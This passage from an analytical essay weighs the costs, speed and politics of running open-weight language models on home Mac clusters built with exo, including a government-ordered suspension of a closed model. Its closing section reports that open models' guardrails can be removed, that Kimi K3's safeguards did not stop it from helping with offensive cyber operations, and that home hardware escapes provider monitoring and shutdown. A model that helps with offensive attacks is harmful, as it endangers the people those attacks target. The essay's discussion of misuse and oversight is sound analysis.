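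For models that fit on a graphics card, Cheema doesn't recommend a Mac either. At the AI Engineer workshop, he said that the RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory but roughly double the bandwidth of his Macs, at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. He suggested the card for someone who wanted to run a dense Gemma 4 model as a coding agent.

### Can one person fill a batch?

Cheema raised the batching objection himself at the workshop. He said that if batching made the cloud a hundred times cheaper, local AI would always be expensive by comparison. That ratio was hypothetical, but by the figures above, a cluster that generates text about 4% of the time does cost a hundred times as much per token as a busy H100.

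He answered that one person can also send many requests at once, according to AI Engineer. Some systems already assign several agents to one question, and others generate ten answers and pick the best. He thought a batch of eight would suit a Mac well.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate this, because each request can use different parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight of them for each token. Eight unrelated requests would need about 57 different experts per layer, so to write eight tokens the Macs would read about seven times as much expert data as they would for one. All eight requests share only the parameters that every token uses, about 17 billion. The number of parameters read per token therefore falls by less than half, from 37 billion to about 20 billion.

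On a cluster, however, overhead takes more time than reading. Four M3 Ultras spend about 6 of the 31 milliseconds per token on reading and the rest on overhead. If all eight requests could share that overhead, the Macs would generate eight tokens every 50 milliseconds, or 160 per second. The hardware cost would fall from $13 to about $2.60 per million tokens, close to the H100's. These figures are a best-case calculation, not a measurement, and assume that the overhead doesn't grow, that the prompts take no time to read and that the eight agents never stop.

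EXO Labs' 2024 tests with several requests at once are less encouraging, since a cluster of three Macs generated less text per Mac than a single Mac did. But those tests used a small model and exo's older pipeline method, so they don't rule out larger gains now.

Cheema's argument is therefore plausible for an owner who has enough work to keep the cluster busy. But he says his own is mostly idle. He would like an assistant to run on it all day, looking for news and thinking about his company's future, since he wouldn't be paying for its tokens. That would lower his cost per token, but partly because he would be producing tokens he might not have bought from a cloud service.

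An audience member asked about renting out spare capacity, and another compared the idea to home cryptocurrency mining, which industrial operations made unprofitable. Cheema agreed that a business built only on paying people for their hardware probably wouldn't work. He was more interested in selling cheap tasks with a 24-hour deadline, but only once a great many people own capable machines.

His other answer was that models may come to learn from each user. A provider couldn't then process different people's requests together, because each person's model would have different parameters, so Cheema expects local AI to become ten times more competitive. The arithmetic partly supports him. Eight H100s cost $9.36 an hour, and with only one customer they would have to generate about 185 tokens per second to match the always-busy cluster's $14 per million tokens.

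But the cloud would still have an advantage without batching, because when one customer stops, the provider can load another customer's model onto the same chips. To compete with a home cluster at 10% use, those eight H100s would need to generate only about 18 tokens per second, plus enough to make up for the loading time.

Cheema acknowledged that personalisation may not require a separate model for each user either. In its 2026 conference session, Apple fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on four Macs with mlx_lm.lora, which by default trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A provider could therefore keep the original model in memory for all users and still batch most of the work.

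### The owner's time

These costs exclude the owner's labour. An hour of maintenance a week, valued at $50, comes to $7,800 over three years. That is more than the electricity would cost and adds about $27 per million tokens at 10% use.

An early adopter may need more than an hour a week. Geerling wrote that the Macs "performed great... when they performed". He was glad to have a script that could restart the whole cluster quickly. When he ran a scientific benchmark over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both Macs crashed within a minute or so. He was using prerelease software, and many bugs were fixed while he was testing.

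His complaints about macOS were unrelated to exo. He maintains a popular tool for automating Macs but still finds Linux clusters easier to manage. For example, he couldn't install a macOS upgrade through a remote command line and had to use the graphical interface on each machine. He also doubted that the Thunderbolt cables, which don't lock in place, would be reliable in many environments. A commenter in the December thread who had managed both systems professionally said that Macs are as easy to run as Linux machines once an administrator has learned Apple's management tools. Few home users will want to learn those tools for four computers, though.

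Storage is another cost. Cheema said at the workshop that exo keeps essentially the whole model on every machine's drive, so the others can take over if one disappears. The M5 Ultra prices above include one terabyte of storage, which holds one 493-gigabyte copy of Muse Spark Open but not two.

A buyer also depends on exo, a small company. Its developers had already fallen silent once, and Geerling said this left him with "underlying trust issues". The risk is smaller than it was, because others could maintain the open-source program and Apple's own software can now run a cluster without it.

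Apple has also made the setup easier. In December 2025 Geerling had to start each Mac in recovery mode and type a command to enable RDMA. By June 2026 Apple had added a switch in the system settings, though its demonstration still relied on the command line and a configuration file listing every machine.

An app called Harbor may also remove those steps. Aaron Perris, who looks for evidence of unreleased Apple products, posted its description on X on 10 November 2026, and 男子ハック's *Apple、MacをローカルAIサーバー化する新アプリ「Harbor」を開発中か* (2026) reproduces it. According to the description, Harbor detects Macs connected by Thunderbolt 5, forms a cluster and downloads models, all without the command line. Qureshi (2026) reports in *Apple's Claris is Testing an App That Turns Macs into a Private AI Server* that the app comes from Claris, which Apple owns. Harbor is in private preview and has no announced release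 date. If it works as described, owners will spend less time on set-up, and exo will lose much of its advantage in ease of use on Macs.

### The $5,000 forecast

Cheema concedes most of the objection for now. He estimates that the cluster he expected to generate 20 tokens per second costs about $40,000, and he recommends buying hardware now mainly to experiment. He mentioned people who spend $1,000 a day on tokens as natural customers for a machine whose only running cost is electricity. But the cluster in the worked example can generate at most 2.6 million tokens a day. It could replace $1,000 of daily spending only if cloud tokens cost almost $400 per million, or if much of the spending went on something other than output tokens.

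Cheema forecast that within 18 months $5,000 would buy performance close to the frontier, "running quite fast". He made the forecast at a workshop that AI Engineer lists for 8 April 2026, so the 18 months end in October 2027.

Cutting the price from $40,000 to $5,000 while raising the speed from 20 tokens per second to the 50 that Cheema says cloud users expect would be a twentyfold improvement in speed per dollar. He believes that better models, hardware-aware software and faster low-level code could together deliver a hundredfold improvement. His forecast requires much faster progress than the research he cited on local AI shows. A related Stanford analysis found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3 times between 2023 and 2025, or about 3.5 times in 18 months. That analysis measured improvement per watt rather than per dollar, and progress may have sped up since then.

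Memory prices have risen since Cheema spoke. The cheapest M5 Ultra Mac Studio costs $5,499. At the price he gave for a DGX Spark, $5,000 buys one machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 200 billion parameters at four bits each. Unless memory becomes much cheaper by October 2027, his forecast depends on a model of that size nearly matching frontier models.

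## Whether home clusters help or hurt the case for open-weight models

If home clusters are slower than the cloud and cost more, the main reason to own one is independence from cloud companies. Cheema has argued for that independence since exo's launch. In the July 2024 Hacker News thread, he objected to a future in which every AI model would run "in a giant datacenter controlled by one company".

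Cheema gave the fuller argument at the AI Engineer workshop in 2026. The name exo comes from "exocortex", an external extension of the brain, and Cheema thinks AI will become something like that as it takes on more of a person's work. He asked, "do I actually want to rent my brain?" If models stay closed, he said, a few companies will have the most capable ones and will "rent-seek", or use that position to extract more money. They can also cut people off, as happened to a friend of his in cybersecurity who was testing a system's defences to secure it and lost access to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Cheema wants open models to compete with closed ones, but he said that if running a frontier model takes a million dollars of hardware, most people still can't use it. Affordable home hardware is meant to remove that barrier.

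The last step is the weakest, because people can use an open model without owning the machine it runs on. Ahmad Osman, who moderates the LocalLLaMA forum, sat on the 2026 panel with Cheema and counted even rented clusters as local. He cared about control of the hardware, software and model.

On that panel, recorded by Khalil and colleagues, Cheema applied the argument to businesses. He said they don't want to be "told what they can do by Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Nor do they want to lose a model overnight "because of some safety risk or whatever". (The transcript doesn't label its speakers, but the summary published with it attributes this part of the discussion to Cheema.)

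He ended by recommending RightToIntelligence.org, a new website for people who want to help without doing technical work. He said it would let them advocate for open source and maintain "freedom of intelligence", but he didn't name any law or policy that the campaign supports or opposes. Osman's separate campaign has a fuller list of aims. *Opensource AI Must Win* (Osman, 2026) says that access must not depend on closed services or on prices set by a few companies, and that open models should remain "locally deployable".

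### The Fable interruption

The panel met just after Anthropic restored a model it had withdrawn from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a 12 June order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), from The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, explains that the company had no reliable way to check who was covered. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

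Joseph Nelson, chief executive of the computer-vision company Roboflow, told the panel that Fable's return was a reminder of why builders need access to frontier intelligence. The interruption supports Cheema's warning that a model can disappear within hours. Anthropic's account also partly supports his impatience with safety reasons. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

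But the government forced this withdrawal, and Anthropic objected to it. A home cluster couldn't have run Fable, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, a competitor's model, or an open model on a cloud service. A cluster owner could have run the same open models, usually more slowly.

### Who can run the best open models

Cheema's remark about million-dollar hardware also applies, on a smaller scale, to a $40,000 cluster. Downloadable weights give little independence to people who can't afford to run them. The largest open models are also growing. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At four bits each, K3's parameters take 1.4 terabytes.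 Four M5 Ultra Macs with 256 gigabytes each can't hold them, and four with 512 gigabytes each cost $89,196.

In the 2024 thread, a user called wokwokwok defended exo by arguing that if Meta released another model with about 400 billion parameters, exo would let most people try it, not just those with a $7,000 Mac Studio. So far, though, the clusters that run models of that size at a useful speed have been made of Mac Studios or DGX Sparks, and few people own several of these machines.

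One reply is that prices will fall, as Cheema's $5,000 forecast assumes. Another is that most people don't need the largest models. In *My local model setup on an M4 Pro Mac mini*, Lewis (2026) describes using a single machine with 48 gigabytes of memory. His main model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. He wants local models to handle "the 80% of requests" that don't need GPT-5 or Claude Opus, though he doesn't say how he arrived at 80%. On the panel, Osman said that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on an iPhone was as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, but he gave no test results.

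Better small models would let many more people run AI at home. Lewis doesn't use a cluster, though, and he still uses cloud models for harder work. As a single cheap machine becomes able to do more, the case for local AI gets stronger, but fewer people need several machines.

Clusters make more sense for organisations that need a large model and can't send their data elsewhere. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models. A clinic or law office might find $40,000 reasonable for such work. Such organisations are a much smaller group than the people Cheema has in mind when he talks about renting one's brain.

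### Switching hosts instead of buying hardware

In exo's launch thread, a user called tarruda said they would rather have a weaker model that was always available than a strong one that a third party could shut down. Aurornis replied that this wasn't really a problem, because every project they had worked with could switch between hosted models and adding another was trivial. Another user, jumpCastle, suggested that services such as RunPod, which rents out GPUs, solved half of the concerns about hosted models. These users were debating local models in general, and Cheema didn't join that part of the discussion.

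Aurornis's argument is even stronger for open models than for closed ones. If a closed model disappears, its users have to switch to a different model, which may behave differently, whereas users of an open model can switch to another host that runs the same weights. Competition between hosts also limits what they can charge. Cheema's friend lost access to three companies that each control their own models, but could still have run an open model on a rented GPU. Open weights therefore give people most of the protection Cheema wants, even if they never buy a cluster.

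Home hardware still adds privacy. In the same thread, jrm4 planned to give an AI a digital journal of their whole life, but only on a model running locally. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of Fable users' data so that it can study attacks on the model's safeguards. A company that hosts open models may promise to keep no data, but its customers have to trust that promise.

Home hardware also works offline. A user called PostOnce pointed out that bad weather can leave whole towns without internet for days. Working offline helps only if the power stays on, though, and a cluster of Mac Studios is harder to keep running on a battery than a laptop is.

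The third advantage is protection from rules that bind every host. An order like the Fable one could force every American host to stop serving an open model to foreign customers. Copies at home would keep working, even if using them were illegal. This matters most under repressive governments. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, calls open-weight models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. An activist has good reason to want a private copy, but is more likely to need a small model on a laptop than a $40,000 cluster.

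No hardware can protect people if developers stop publishing good models. A downloaded model keeps working but falls further behind as newer closed models come out. According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic has proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones. Any of these could slow the release of new open models. Nelson told the panel that open models were increasingly in question and needed advocates. If he is right, campaigns like Right to Intelligence may do more for Cheema's goal than cheaper clusters would.

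### How far behind the open models are

In the December 2025 Hacker News thread about RDMA, one commenter wrote that the downside of local hardware was being "stuck with inferior LLMs" and put the best open model an order of magnitude behind the closed ones. In another Hacker News thread, the owner of a Mac with a lot of memory said its output didn't come close to that of the latest Claude or ChatGPT. Both commenters were talking about local AI in general, not exo.

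Measurements from 2026 show a smaller gap, usually expressed as the time since closed models reached the same level. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May that, on an index combining many tests, the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The newest figure is from October and covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on that measure, six to seven months behind.

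*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. The best open models are still "inferior," as the commenter says, but calling the gap an order of magnitude now looks like an exaggeration.

The gap is probably wider at home, because an owner whose machines can't hold K3 has to choose a smaller model or compress K3 further. Speed matters too. The commentator Zvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of K3's benchmark scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable does in similar tests. A data centre can generate those tokens quickly, but the owner of a home cluster running at 20 or 30 tokens per second may wait a long time for the same quality.

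How much a gap of several months matters depends on which of Cheema's arguments one accepts. He expects everyday tasks to stop benefiting from more intelligence, and if they do, the gap will hardly matter for them. But at the same workshop he said that people now need AI "to basically be competitive in any field". If that is true, people who rely on a home cluster are at a disadvantage against those with the newest closed models.

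One commenter in the December thread suggested using local models for 90% of tokens and hosted ones for the rest. Cheema gave similar advice on the panel, encouraging people to use frontier models to set up more efficient systems that run on open ones. This is sensible, but people who do it still depend on closed providers for the hardest work, where losing access would probably hurt most.

### Misuse and oversight

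Providers also limit misuse through the control that Cheema objects to. Anthropic says it combines safeguards in Fable with monitoring to detect and stop attacks. A provider can also suspend an account or, as in June, withdraw a model. None of these measures apply to a copy on someone's own computer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that people can remove an open model's guardrails.

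Cheema's story about his friend shows why the two concerns are hard to separate. A provider that sees only the requests may not be able to tell whether someone is testing a system's defences or attacking it. Mishcon de Reya lists authorised security testing as a legitimate use of open models, and a model at home would have let the friend carry on, but it would also let a real attacker do so.

Tests of Kimi K3 provide some evidence of this risk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found K3 significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, and that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive operations. When a model doesn't refuse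 harmful requests, monitoring by whoever hosts it becomes more important.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. Özcan and Petropoulos, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warn that without substantial progress on standards, each new open-weight model is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public". Both arguments concern publishing weights and would apply even if exo didn't exist.

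Home hardware currently seems to add little to that risk, because anyone planning to misuse an open model can rent GPUs. Eight H100s have enough memory for the four-bit version of GLM-5.1 that Cheema ran on his cluster. Even at twice the owner's cost of $9.36 an hour, renting them for 40 hours would cost about $750, compared with $40,000 for the Macs. The rented chips could also produce far more text. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that specialised models for offensive cyber operations, built to run on private infrastructure, were already appearing on darknet forums in early 2025.

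Renting hardware leaves some oversight in place. The rental company usually has an account and a payment record, and it can cut the customer off, even if it never reads the prompts. A home cluster removes that last check. The effect is small while a cluster costs as much as a car. But if Cheema's $5,000 machine arrives and performs nearly as well as frontier systems, many more people will have a capable model that nobody else can monitor or switch off, including some whom a provider would have had good reason to stop.

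The objections about speed and cost therefore weaken both the case for access and the worry about misuse. A critic who thinks home clusters are too slow and expensive to be useful has little reason to think them very dangerous today. But the cheaper and faster machines Cheema hopes for would make misuse a more pressing concern.

Safeguards that depend on a host can't solve the problem, so a lot depends on what developers do before they publish the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats the technical problems in this field as unsolved. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, a researcher is fairly hopeful that some methods can meaningfully reduce the risks. Safeguards built into the weights would remain in place on a home cluster if they were hard enough to remove.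 Governments could also test models before release, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the voluntary American review programme apparently leaves open-weight models out.

No critic seems to have put the misuse argument to Cheema, and he doesn't appear to have answered it in public. He dismisses the subject with the phrase "some safety risk or whatever." He could fairly reply that rented GPUs already make misuse possible and that home clusters add little. But that reply would weaken his case, because rented GPUs also give honest users much of the independence he wants them to get from owning a cluster.
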